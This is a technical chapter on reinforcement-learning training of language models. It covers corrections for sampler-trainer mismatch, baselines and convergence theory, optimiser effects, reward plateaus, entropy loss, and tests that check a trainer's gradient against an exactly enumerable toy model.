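The new score averages to zero over the sampler's tokens at every prefix, which removes the drift and leaves only the signal. The correction doesn't depend on which token the sampler draws, so it avoids the noise of a large random weight. It can also be combined with truncated weights, in which case the trainer subtracts the average weighted score.

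With centered rewards, the average gradient in the two-token example is 0.020 without weights and 0.037 with weights truncated at 2, whatever constant the developer adds to the rewards. Both averages point in the right direction but are smaller than the exact gradient of 0.090, because each is still a covariance over the sampler's tokens and this sampler rarely draws the correct one. The error is small when the two copies assign nearly the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge.

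Computing the exact average score requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens and a batch of 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each, storing these probabilities would take about 20 terabytes. The practical version stores only the 128 most likely tokens at each position. For the rest, it uses the trainer's probabilities, rescaled so that all the probabilities at that position sum to one.

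In Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, this shortcut performed as well as the full calculation. Bai and colleagues instead estimated the average from extra tokens drawn from the sampler, which avoids the shortcut's bias. They got better final scores this way, but their mathematics comparisons used a single run per setting, so the disagreement is unresolved.

In the largest tests of score centering, Marek and Ryabinin trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics, using increasingly coarse samplers. With an 8-bit sampler, even the plain policy gradient remained stable for 800 steps and reached 58% accuracy. When they also stored the sampler's attention cache (its saved calculations for earlier tokens) in 4 bits, the plain gradient collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and weights truncated at 2 reached 51%. With the coarsest sampler, score centering reached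 30%, truncated weights 12%, and every other method less than 5%.

These accuracies are measured on the sampler's own responses during training, so part of the decline may reflect the lower quality of responses from a coarsely rounded sampler. Comparing methods at the same precision is more informative, and in that comparison centering had a clear advantage only under the most severe rounding. Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch severe on purpose, expecting a mild one to do similar damage over a longer run. That is plausible given the feedback, but their runs were too short to test it.

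### A stress test by the Qwen team

Zheng and colleagues worked under conditions closer to production. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens. The sampler used 8-bit numbers and the trainer 16-bit ones. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise, and every run subtracted the group mean.

The first experiments used a single update per batch, so only numerical differences separated the copies of the model. The plain policy gradient with token weights truncated at 5 was the most stable method and had the best benchmark scores. Without the weights, training soon collapsed and the model's entropy dropped sharply.

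This appears to conflict with the stable run that used the plain gradient and an 8-bit sampler on a model of the same size. Response length may explain much of the difference, since Marek and Ryabinin limited responses to 1,024 tokens and note that longer ones increase the mismatch. Their results therefore don't show that a developer can safely omit the weights when training on long reasoning.

Zheng and colleagues also tried dividing each response's loss by its length. Training remained stable, but scores were lower. They attribute the lower scores to the bias this division introduces, although the same division did well on CountDown in the earlier comparison of length divisors.

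Next, they split larger batches into two, four or eight parts and took an update on each. Token weights alone were no longer enough. Without a PPO-style clip, or without a technique called routing replay, training collapsed early. Routing replay records which subnetworks handled each token and makes the trainer use the same ones during the update. It comes in two versions:

| Version | Whose routing the trainer reuses | Where it did better |
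|---|---|---|
| R2 | the trainer's own, from before the batch's first update | two updates per batch |
| R3 | the sampler's | four or eight updates per batch |

The drawback of replay is that the trainer improves a model with forced routing, which differs from the model that will later generate text. R2 leaves the first update of each batch unaffected, which may be why it did better with only two updates per batch. With a single update per batch, R3 brought the copies closer together but did not improve scores, so reducing the mismatch does not always justify changing the model being trained.

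Stable runs eventually reached similar peak accuracy, whether they took one update per batch or several. In this study, the corrections mainly determined whether a run stayed stable, and had less effect on the peak accuracy of stable runs.

### Rounding and age need different corrections

Marek and Ryabinin found that score centering did best with a quantised sampler, but that centering combined with weights did best when they refreshed the sampler only every 64 updates. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why. They split the log-weight of each token into two parts by running the trainer once more with the sampler's older parameters, $\theta_{\text{old}}$:

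$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{q}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

They then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on CountDown for 40 steps, with three runs per setting. The quantised sampler used 8-bit numbers but always had the latest parameters. The stale sampler kept the initial parameters throughout. The model began at 8.2% accuracy, and on-policy training raised it to 46.5%. The corrections gave these final accuracies, in per cent:

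| Correction | Quantised sampler | Stale sampler | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain gradient) | 26.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Token weights truncated at 2 | 43.2 | 20.9 | 27.1 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Score centering with truncated weights | 46.0 | 32.0 | 30.5 |

With the quantised sampler, centering alone matched on-policy training. The test had only 64 problems, so the differences among the three corrections in that column may be noise, but the 20-point gap between them and the plain gradient is too large to dismiss as noise. With the stale sampler, centering alone barely improved on the initial model, and even the best correction in the table remained far below on-policy training.

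The numerical discrepancy of the quantised sampler stayed at about 0.02 per token throughout training, so it adds a roughly constant bias, most of which centering removes. The other part of the mismatch, the policy lag, grows with every update, and an imperfect correction can make it grow faster.

When the trainer has already made a bad token very unlikely, a stale sampler still draws it as often as before. With centering alone, each draw pushes the token's probability down again at full strength. An importance weight weakens this push because it shrinks as the trainer's probability falls. The measurements fit this account. Halfway through training with centering, tokens from responses with negative advantages had an average lag of −0.66, compared with −0.37 for those with positive advantages. With token weights, the two groups did not differ.

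Two trainers can both use PPO with $\epsilon=0.2$ and have very different protection against old data, because the clip's effect depends on which probability is in the denominator of the ratio. Marek and Ryabinin divided by the sampler's recorded probabilities, and PPO kept working with a stale sampler. Li, Zhou and Lan divided by the trainer's probabilities from just before each batch, so their clip limited only the movement within a batch and not the lag from earlier ones. PPO finished at 0% with the stale sampler.

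### When weighting fails

Importance weights stop helping once they become too uneven. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a stale sampler, the effective sample size of the token weights fell below half the batch at step 11. The run with truncated weights began to diverge from on-policy training at the same step and finished at 0.5% accuracy. If the log-weights had been normally distributed with the measured average lag, the effective sample size would not have fallen below half until step 14. Real log-weights have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so formulas such as $e^{-0.0004T}$ are likely to be optimistic.

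Li, Zhou and Lan therefore refresh the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below one half. Their full method, DLC, also handles the numerical discrepancy with centering and the policy lag with a PPO-style clip, whose ratio has the sampler's parameters in the denominator. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, DLC reached 51.9% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training. Truncated weights with the same refresh rule averaged 36.6%, because one of the three runs collapsed. DLC needed only one refresh in 40 steps, but without it two of the three runs fell below the initial model's accuracy.

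The evidence for DLC is weaker elsewhere. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it did no better than centering with truncated weights. On an 8-billion-parameter model, with one run per method, accuracy was 51.4% with centering alone, 51.0% with truncated weights, 51.8% with both, and 49.6% with DLC. The study's main measure was KL divergence from an on-policy run. This divergence was about 30 times as large for centering alone as for DLC, yet centering alone had slightly higher accuracy. The divergence is evidently an imperfect guide to model quality.

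DLC is also slow. Its steps took 113 seconds, compared with 53 for truncated weights, though about 19 of the 113 seconds came from a redundant calculation. Recording the 128 most likely tokens roughly doubled generation time in this software. Marek and Ryabinin reported an overhead of less than 1% of total training time with a custom sampler, so how much time centering adds depends heavily on the implementation.

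Besides the extreme case of a sampler fixed for 40 steps, Li, Zhou and Lan tested a more typical asynchronous setup. The 1.7-billion-parameter sampler received new parameters after every update, and tokens were about three versions old on average. Truncated weights reached 52.9%, DLC 55.9% and on-policy training 56.8%, in one run each. The plain gradient still fell to 0%. M2PO, which drops tokens until a measure of the weights' spread is low enough, finished at 23.8%, below the initial model's 33.4%. The choice of correction can thus make a large difference even under ordinary staleness.

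Another option is to keep the copies from moving far apart, which Bai and colleagues do by combining score centering with a KL penalty toward the sampler. Their tests include agent tasks, where one action can change every later choice, so the sampler's continuations may be a poor guide to what the trainer would do next. On BabyAI, a navigation game, the penalised version with truncated weights scored about 18%, while the best method outside the family scored 1.8%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored 74.8%, but so did importance weights with a PPO-style clip. On AppWorld, which tests the use of everyday apps, it scored 14.0% against 12.3% for centering, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

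### What to log

The total gap between the copies is not enough to choose a correction, since rounding and age call for different ones. The following quantities separate the causes or give early warning:

| Quantity | How to measure it | Reported values |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical discrepancy | compare the two copies with the same parameters | about 0.02 per token for an 8-bit sampler, below 0.001 for a 16-bit one |
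| Policy lag | compare the trainer's current and older parameters | −0.15 per token on average when weighting began to fail |
| Effective sample size of token weights | average the squared lag weights over the batch and invert | weighting failed below one half |
| Off-support share | see below | at most 14% before collapse, about 90% at collapse |
| Entropy | average over the trainer's token probabilities | a sharp drop when the Qwen team removed the weights |

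The numerical values all come from Li, Zhou and Lan's small CountDown models, so they are only starting points for other systems. The threshold of one half applies only to token weights. It would be far too strict for whole responses, because harmless rounding can reduce the effective sample size to a few per cent when responses are 10,000 tokens long.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues scale the step size instead of applying a fixed threshold to whole responses. They multiply it by the square root of the ratio of the batch's effective share to its value in an on-policy step, so if the share falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the step size halves. With this rule and a baseline adjusted for the weights, a tool-using model trained on data two updates old matched the best synchronous accuracy in about 42 hours instead of 105. Smaller steps slow the damage from old data, but in the 8-billion-parameter test with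 a fixed sampler, the same method reached 42.6%, well below the result with truncated token weights.

The off-support share can reveal a failure that the other measurements can miss. When DLC ran without refreshing the sampler, the two failed runs looked normal on the sampler's text. The trainer had moved probability to tokens that the sampler almost never drew, so neither weighting nor centering could act on them. To detect this, the developer generates responses with the trainer and uses them to measure its KL divergence from the sampler's model. The off-support share is the part of that divergence that comes from tokens with probability below 0.001 under the sampler's model.

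Generating these responses also lets the developer grade them. The reward on the training batch measures the sampler's performance, and Bai and colleagues found that a stale sampler can keep receiving good rewards while the model in training gets worse.

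## Taking steps and finding rare answers

An unbiased gradient estimate equals the true gradient on average. The trainer must still choose the step size, and the optimiser usually modifies the estimate before applying it. Whether the model learns also depends on how often it already produces good answers.

### What the convergence theorem promises

The standard theory assumes that the objective is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move. For one step of size $\alpha$ along an unbiased estimate $\hat g$ of the true gradient $g$, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, give the usual bound:

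$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_{t+1})]-J(\theta_t)\;\ge\;\Big(\alpha-\frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\Big)\|g\|^2-\frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)$$

The first term is the progress from the step, and the second is how much noise reduces that progress. Halving a small step roughly halves the first term but quarters the second, so sufficiently small steps improve the objective on average.

Let $V$ be an upper limit on the variance and $\Delta$ the most by which the objective can still rise. Adding the bound over $T$ steps of constant size $\alpha\le1/L$ and rearranging gives

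$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|g_t\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2\Delta}{\alpha T}+\alpha LV$$

A longer run shrinks the first term but not the second, the noise term. If the step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, as with $1/t$, the noise term also goes to zero. The average squared gradient, weighted by step size, then falls to zero, so training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

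This can take a long time. With the best constant step size for a run of $T$ steps, the right-hand side falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, so halving the guaranteed length of the gradient takes 16 times as many steps. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) also treats noise as the method's main weakness, because it prevents convergence when the step size is fixed and slows progress when the step size shrinks.

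A stationary point can also be a bad policy. When a single logit controls the success probability $p$, the gradient is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.001 whether the model solves the problem 99.9% of the time or 0.1%. The bound applies only to the average over runs, so any single run can still go badly.

Much more is known about bandit problems, in which a policy chooses once from a fixed list of actions, each with its own logit. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that REINFORCE with any constant step size, however large, converges to the best action with probability 1, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. The proof relies on the fact that softmax updates shrink as an action's probability $\pi$ approaches 1, because drawing the action moves its logit in proportion to $1-\pi$. Even if the policy drew the same action every time, the combined probability of the others would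 shrink no faster than $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. The sum $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$ grows without bound, so the policy is certain to try another action eventually.

The two-action process that Williams warned about lacks this brake. Each draw of one action can cut the other's probability by a constant fraction, so the policy may never try the other action again.

The bandit theorem does not limit how long convergence may take, and a language model's responses do not have separate logits as the bandit's actions do. Huang and colleagues constructed a problem where even exact gradients stall for an exponentially long time, so a guarantee of eventual convergence can be of little practical use.

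### An average change of zero

Suppose a policy picks its usual token with probability 0.9, a single logit controls that probability, and every answer earns a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, and the expected gradient is zero. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, a single draw still changes the policy:

| Token drawn | Chance | Change in logit | New probability of the usual token |
|---|---|---|---|
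| usual | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.909 |
| other | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.785 |

The average change in the logit is $0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0$. But the average probability falls from 0.9 to 0.896, because probability is a curved function of the logit. Even so, the model becomes more confident nine times in ten.

If a token's probability starts at 0.5, the first update moves it to 0.622 or 0.378, depending on which token is drawn. Either way, the policy's entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.663, and the token drawn first becomes more likely to be drawn next. Over many steps, the policy can come to favour one token by chance, although neither is better. A baseline equal to the constant reward prevents this because it makes every advantage zero.

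### Baselines can change the destination

Two baselines can give the same average gradient and variance but still lead to different policies. Chung and colleagues showed this mainly for the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient so that the size of a step reflects how much the probabilities change. In a bandit problem with a softmax policy, drawing action $a$ moves its logit by $\alpha(r-b)/\pi(a)$. Unlike the ordinary policy gradient step, this step does not shrink to zero as $\pi(a)$ approaches 1.

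In one experiment with two actions, the better action earned a reward of 1, the other earned 0, and the baseline was −1. Both advantages were therefore positive, so sampling either action raised that action's probability. Of the 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worse action, and the largest step size had the highest failure rate.

Another experiment used three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the best action started with a probability of about 0.6%. Baselines 0.5 above and below the minimum-variance value give the same variance as each other. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best action, while all 15 with the higher one found the best. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed, and Chung and colleagues prove that this baseline can fail in a problem where one with higher variance succeeds with probability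 1.

The sign of the advantage explains this. A low baseline gives a mediocre action a positive advantage, so each time the policy samples that action, it becomes more likely to sample it again. With a high baseline, the advantage is negative and the policy becomes less likely to repeat the action it just sampled, which slows learning but keeps the policy trying alternatives.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds a similar benefit in using the exact mean reward as the baseline. As the policy concentrates on a mediocre action, the mean reward approaches that action's reward, so the action's advantage approaches zero. With suitable step sizes, the natural policy gradient then converges to the best action, with an error proportional to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. Without a baseline, it can fail to converge to the best action. The variance is unbounded in both cases,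 so variance reduction cannot explain the difference.

These proofs cover small problems and an algorithm that few language-model trainers use. They still give a reason to prefer the group mean over the minimum-variance baseline, even where the latter takes little compute.

### What the optimiser does to the estimate

Most trainers pass the gradient to Adam, or to its variant AdamW, which also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square:

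$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\hat g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\hat g_t^2$$

Adam moves each parameter by $\eta\,\hat m_t/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ are running averages of the gradient and its square, corrected for starting at zero. The average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages, so an unbiased gradient does not generally produce an unbiased step.

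In the two-token example with rewards of 11 and 10, one sample gradient in ten is 9.9 and the rest are −1, so the average is 0.09. On the first step, $\hat m=\hat g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}=|\hat g|$, so Adam moves by $+\eta$ or $-\eta$ depending only on the sign of the gradient. The average move is $-0.8\eta$, which makes the correct answer less likely. If the policy barely changes over many steps, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ settles near 3.3 and hardly depends on the latest sample, so the average move is about $+0.03\eta$, in the right direction. The distortion is therefore worst at the start of training and when gradients suddenly change size.

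Gradient-norm clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, can cause the same reversal. With a limit of 1, the gradient of 9.9 becomes 1 and the average is again −0.8. Subtracting the mean reward avoids the problem here, because the sample gradients become 0.81 and 0.01, both below the limit. Averaging over a large batch before clipping also helps. But a rare success often produces an unusually large gradient, so clipping tends to weaken the most informative samples. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) advises against combining gradient clipping with REINFORCE, but did not test the effect.

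Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the estimate by a step size and does nothing else, so its steps stay unbiased. It does badly in pretraining. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026), a 124-million-parameter model reached a validation loss of 3.34 with Adam and 5.00 with SGD. Reinforcement learning appears to be different. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained three models with GRPO on mathematics and reported these averages over six benchmarks, in per cent, with responses of up to 8,000 tokens:

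| Model | AdamW | AdamW without momentum (RMSProp) | SGD with momentum | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 58.2 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6 | 28.4 | 27.9 | 29.6 |

Two of the six benchmarks have 30 questions each, so a single answer moves the average by more than half a point. The table shows no clear winner, which is surprising given the gap in pretraining. SGD needed a much larger learning rate, but it saved 15.7 GB of memory on the smallest model.

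Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that Adam's separate step sizes matter less in reinforcement learning because $\sqrt v$ varies less between parameters. Its standard deviation was 22 times larger in supervised training. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the gradients in reinforcement learning were also smaller overall and Adam responds to relative differences. SGD moved only about 0.01% of the 8-billion-parameter model's weights by more than $10^{-5}$, compared with about 9% for AdamW. Rounding may partly explain this gap, because it discards tiny updates that Adam would have enlarged. If so, even SGD's actual steps are not exactly proportional to the gradient.

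Momentum, $m_t$, is a running average that includes gradients from earlier policies. In supervised training, the latest gradient pointed in almost the same direction as this average, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. In reinforcement learning, the similarity was −0.007. Mukherjee and colleagues take this as a sign that the objective shifts as the policy changes. Sampling noise would also produce a similarity near zero, since two very noisy estimates in billions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular even if the true gradient stays fixed.

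Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* that the usual momentum coefficient of 0.9 is too small. It averages over roughly the last ten gradients, and the policy hardly changes over ten small steps. In their bandit model, the expected benefit shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, but the random variation between runs shrinks only with the square root of the learning rate. At their smallest learning rate, a coefficient of 0.9 gave a benefit of 0.05 times the standard deviation of the difference between runs. When they instead raised the coefficient as the learning rate fell, the benefit was 3.8 times that standard deviation.

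They then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with AdamW. Average accuracy over three runs was 44.2% without momentum, 44.3% with a momentum coefficient of 0.9, and 46.1% with $1-10^{-9}$. After 150 training steps, the last setting amounts to an equal average of every gradient since training began, so the most accurate setting was also the furthest from an unbiased estimate of the current gradient.

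Results with other optimisers are similar. Muon reshapes the update to each weight matrix so that all its directions have about the same size. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with AdamW over three runs, using the best learning rate for each. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 78.2% on MATH-500 with Muon and 77.8% with AdamW, a difference well within the variation between runs. Muon worked best with learning rates two to four times larger than AdamW's. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes using Muon without momentum, so that each update depended only on the current batch, but includes no controlled comparison.

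On this evidence, the bias that optimisers introduce has not reduced accuracy much. Tuning the learning rate separately for each optimiser matters more than keeping the step unbiased.

### The plateau

Rare answers are a harder problem, and removing all noise does not solve it. Suppose one logit controls success and the trainer follows the exact gradient. Each step moves the logit by $\eta\,p(1-p)$, and the success rate moves $p(1-p)$ times as far as the logit. The success rate therefore grows by about $\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2$ per step. With $\eta=1$, the number of steps needed to get from $p_0$ to one half is about

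$$\int_{p_0}^{1/2}\frac{dp}{p^2(1-p)^2}=\frac1{p_0}-\frac1{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

For small $p_0$, the first term dominates, so a problem that starts ten times harder takes about ten times as long. The same calculation works for other objectives:

| Starting success rate | Steps on expected reward | Steps with division by the standard deviation | Steps of supervised training on the correct answer | Groups of 16 with no success |
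|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 5 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 108 | 20 | 6 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 63 | 8 | 98% |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the time grow like $1/\sqrt{p_0}$, but that column assumes very large groups. In a group of 16, the division raises a hard prompt's weight to at most about 4, while the 63 steps in the last row require a starting weight of 32. Supervised training increases $\log p$, whose gradient is $1-p$, so it is fastest when $p$ is near 0, where REINFORCE is slowest. This is a strong reason to start with supervised training when examples are available.

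Sampling makes the wait for a correct answer less predictable. At a success rate of 0.001, the first correct answer takes 1,000 responses on average, or about 63 groups of 16. Until then, the baseline makes every advantage zero. Filtering out groups with no correct answers saves computation but does not produce a correct answer.

The same problem arises with graded rewards. Because the average score is zero, the gradient for a prompt equals the covariance between reward and score, which gives the bound

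$$\|\nabla_\theta J_x\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(r\mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\mid x\big]}$$

If nearly all responses to a prompt earn about the same reward, the gradient for that prompt is small, even if a much better response exists. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related bound and found such prompts in common benchmarks. Brief supervised training beforehand, on as few as 1% of the prompts, could be enough to restore a useful gradient.

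In 2025, Razin and colleagues applied the argument to reward models. They proved that a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can still train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one, if it gives the policy's typical responses nearly equal scores. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant would not fix this, because it scales every prompt's gradient by the same factor.

In real models, unlike in these calculations, prompts share parameters, so progress on easier problems can raise the success rate on a hard one before the model has ever solved it.

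### A warning from machine translation

Choshen and colleagues examined the plateau in 2019, when researchers used REINFORCE mostly for translation. They simulated the choice of one token from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from the probabilities of a real translation model. The reward was 2 for the best token, 1 for the ten tokens that were initially most likely, and 0 for all others.

The best token became the most likely one if it started as the second most likely, but not within 100,000 steps if it started third or fourth. When it started lower, its probability barely rose even after a million steps. Meanwhile, the policy's entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001, so almost all the probability was on one token, which was often only the second-best.

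The gradient for each token's logit is its probability times its advantage. Suppose the average reward is 0.7, a popular token has a probability of 0.6 and a reward of 1, and the best token has a probability of 0.02 and a reward of 2. The popular token's gradient is $0.6\times0.3=0.18$, while the best token's is only $0.02\times1.3=0.026$. The popular token's probability therefore rises first, and the best token's probability falls below 0.02 before it starts to rise.

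In another simulation, every token earned a reward of 1. Taking one step from each of 10,000 starting distributions lowered average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. Choshen and colleagues call this effect peakiness.

They then trained a full German-to-English system. REINFORCE raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73, but a constant reward of 1 raised it to 30.72. They concluded that the gains in translation might come largely from sharper distributions rather than from the reward. In about half of the contexts, the reference token was not among the model's top three, so, judging by the simulation, REINFORCE had little chance of promoting it.

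Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the test in two settings. In one, the model had already trained on the same kind of text. In the other, it had to adapt to a new domain. BLEU scores were:

| Training | Familiar domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
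| REINFORCE, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE, average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |

The reward made little difference where the model had little left to learn, which may explain the original result, but it mattered a great deal in the new domain. The constant reward sharpened the model's distributions more than any other method in the table but brought no gain, so sharpness alone cannot explain the improvements. Sampling at a higher temperature also moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks.

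Minimum risk training did best, although Choshen and colleagues had proved that it does not maximise expected reward. It rescales the probabilities of the sampled responses so that they sum to one, which biases the gradient. In their counterexample, it settles at an expected reward of about 0.5605, only slightly below the maximum of 0.5625, though they note that the error can be larger in other problems.

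### Losing entropy

Sharper distributions are also a concern in training for reasoning. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, describe an approximation by Cui and colleagues for the effect of one update on entropy $H$. Including the step size $\eta$, it is

$$H_{\text{new}}-H_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log\pi(y\mid x),\,A(x,y)\big)$$

Entropy falls when likely responses have higher advantages than unlikely ones, and rises when the reverse is true. For example, when a model learns a problem with two possible answers, entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 as the success rate goes from 0.1 to 0.5, then falls back to 0.33 as the rate reaches 0.9. Some loss of entropy is therefore expected when training succeeds.

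A model that loses entropy too early stops sampling the alternatives it would need to improve. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first twelfth of training. They fitted accuracy $R$ to entropy $H$ as $R=-a\,e^{H}+b$, which predicts a maximum accuracy of $b-a$ when entropy reaches zero. The fit describes runs that did nothing to preserve entropy, so this maximum is not a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

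By contrast, Chen and colleagues cite work that improved accuracy by minimising entropy directly, without any correct answers to check against. But they conclude from their own experiments that lower entropy alone is not enough to improve a model. PPO's clipping can also lower entropy, so a fall in entropy does not show that the model is learning from its reward.

Keeping entropy at a useful level can take several attempts. In Verma (2026), *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a search agent's entropy collapsed at step 30, and the next two versions ran into what the book calls an "entropy-explosion trap". A developer should therefore watch for both falling and rising entropy.

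### New solutions or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. They usually test this with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ for a problem with success rate $p$.

Suppose training raises one problem's success rate from 30% to 95% but lowers another's from 2% to 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the original model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

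Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this pattern in practice. Trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them with many. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses can inflate such scores, but the team also read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning. Verma agrees in a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", based on runs on one or a few GPUs.

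Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The trained model also solved some tasks that the original had failed at every attempt. The gains in pass@$k$ were largest where the original model was weakest, but pass@$k$ fell on some mathematics tasks.

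These findings are compatible because the runs differed in length, tasks and safeguards against collapse. The training recipe affects how many problems a model can still solve in several attempts, as the gains from Yao and colleagues' KL penalty showed.

Failure at every attempt is also weaker evidence than it seems that a model cannot solve a problem. A model with a 2.3% success rate would still fail 128 times in a row about 5% of the time. Training that draws many thousands of responses could find and reinforce such a rare solution.

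The distinction also depends on what counts as a solution. Suppose a problem needs three independent steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 50%, the model solves the whole problem one time in eight. The training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already take, but the full solution would probably look new in a test with 100 attempts.

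## Testing a trainer with rewards that carry no information

A trainer with a biased gradient can run without errors and still raise the reward, so training curves are a poor way to find mistakes. A developer can instead check the gradient on a model with few enough possible responses to list them all, then check the full system by training it on rewards unrelated to the responses.

### Enumerating every response

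Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and every response is two tokens long, so there are nine possible responses. The model has three logits for the first token and three for the second token after each possible first one, which makes twelve parameters in all. The probabilities of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at every position, and the reward is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is $0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2=0.46$.

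The developer computes the exact gradient by writing the expected reward as a sum over the nine responses and differentiating it. This uses no sampling or surrogate loss, so bugs in those parts of the trainer can't affect the result. The exact gradient with respect to the first token's logits is (0.084, −0.048, −0.036).

The developer then runs the trainer's own sampler and loss code on the toy model many times and averages the gradients. The average won't match the true gradient exactly, so the developer compares the difference with the average's standard error, which is the standard deviation of the sampled gradients divided by the square root of their number. For plain REINFORCE, the standard deviation of A's component is 0.29, so 10,000 samples give a standard error of about 0.003.

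Adding a known error to the trainer shows whether the test can detect it. One error we can add is top-p sampling with p = 0.9, and another is subtracting the higher reward in each group of two from both rewards. For each error, the table gives the expected average and its gap from the exact value, measured in standard errors after 10,000 gradient estimates.

| Logit | Exact | Top-p sampling | Gap | Higher reward as baseline | Gap |
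|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.084 | 0.111 | 9 | 0.039 | 25 |
| B | −0.048 | −0.056 | 2.5 | −0.022 | 15 |
| C | −0.036 | −0.056 | 39 | −0.017 | 15 |

Top-p sampling never draws C, because A and B together reach the 0.9 threshold. The error is obvious in C's component but could be mistaken for chance in B's, so the developer should check every parameter. But with twelve independent components, at least one would be more than two standard errors off about 40% of the time even if the code were correct. Repeating the test with 100 times as many samples settles doubtful cases, because only a real gap becomes ten times as large in standard errors.

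As in the two-token example, the faulty baseline multiplies the gradient by the success rate, here 0.46, so a test that compares only directions would miss the error. The error could also be mistaken for the harmless halving of the gradient that GRPO's group mean causes in groups of two. Changing the starting probabilities distinguishes the two, because only the faulty baseline's factor changes with the success rate.

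The developer can also remove the sampling error by feeding all 81 ordered pairs of responses to the loss code and weighting each result by the pair's probability. This test bypasses the sampler, so it can't detect top-p sampling. But if it passes and the sampled version fails, the fault is in the sampler.

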